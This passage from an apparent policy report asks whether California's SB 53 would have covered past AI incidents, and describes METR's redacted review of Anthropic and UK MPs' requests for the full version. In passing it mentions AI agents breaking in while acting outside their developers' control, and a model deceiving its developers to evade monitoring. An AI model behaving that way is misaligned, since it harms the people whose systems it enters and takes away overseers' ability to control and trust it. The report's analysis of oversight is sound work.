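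It is harder to know what the factor of 18 means. A model with a time horizon 18 times longer is not 18 times as dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of this irregularity lies between 2 and 30 minutes, so it matters less for today's models than for those of 2023.

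### Would California's law have required a report?

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, after the earlier episodes. Even if it had applied throughout, it would probably not have required developers to report any of the main ones. Large developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and such incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis by the California State Assembly defined as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Sydney insulted people but did not injure anyone. The Indian test skipped a voluntary review, and GPT-4 was probably too small for the law to cover. The forum hacker took discussions,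 and even a theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Copilot Designer's pictures fell far below the threshold. The agent break-ins came closest, since models were acting outside their developers' control, but they caused no known injuries. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thought it was a mistake that the law did not cover OpenAI's hack.

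SB 53 would do more about the signs that pessimists fear most. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer would still have to judge whether the risk was that high. The report would go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, whose officials may share it with other parts of government, but the law exempts it from public records requests, according to the text published by the law firm Sidley. Developers must also send the state an assessment every three months of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. California could therefore learn of a serious danger sign within weeks without the public hearing about it.

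Employees might report a danger sign that would otherwise stay hidden, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed its protections to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Jones, who did not work on Copilot Designer, would probably not have been covered. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

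### What an evaluator with inside access can add

An outside evaluator can give a second opinion on how serious a sign is, as METR did with Anthropic's threshold. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the most informative evidence, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed. These terms were better than those for an earlier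 review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which Anthropic could have vetoed entirely, though it removed nothing. An evaluator still depends on the company. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

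Members of the British parliament have since tried to see the evidence. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but did not prevent a committee from reading it in private. This answers White's reason well, because a committee does not build AI models, although Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks. Mowshowitz, who accepted the redactions as a condition of getting any report at all, wants the US Congress to subpoena the full version.
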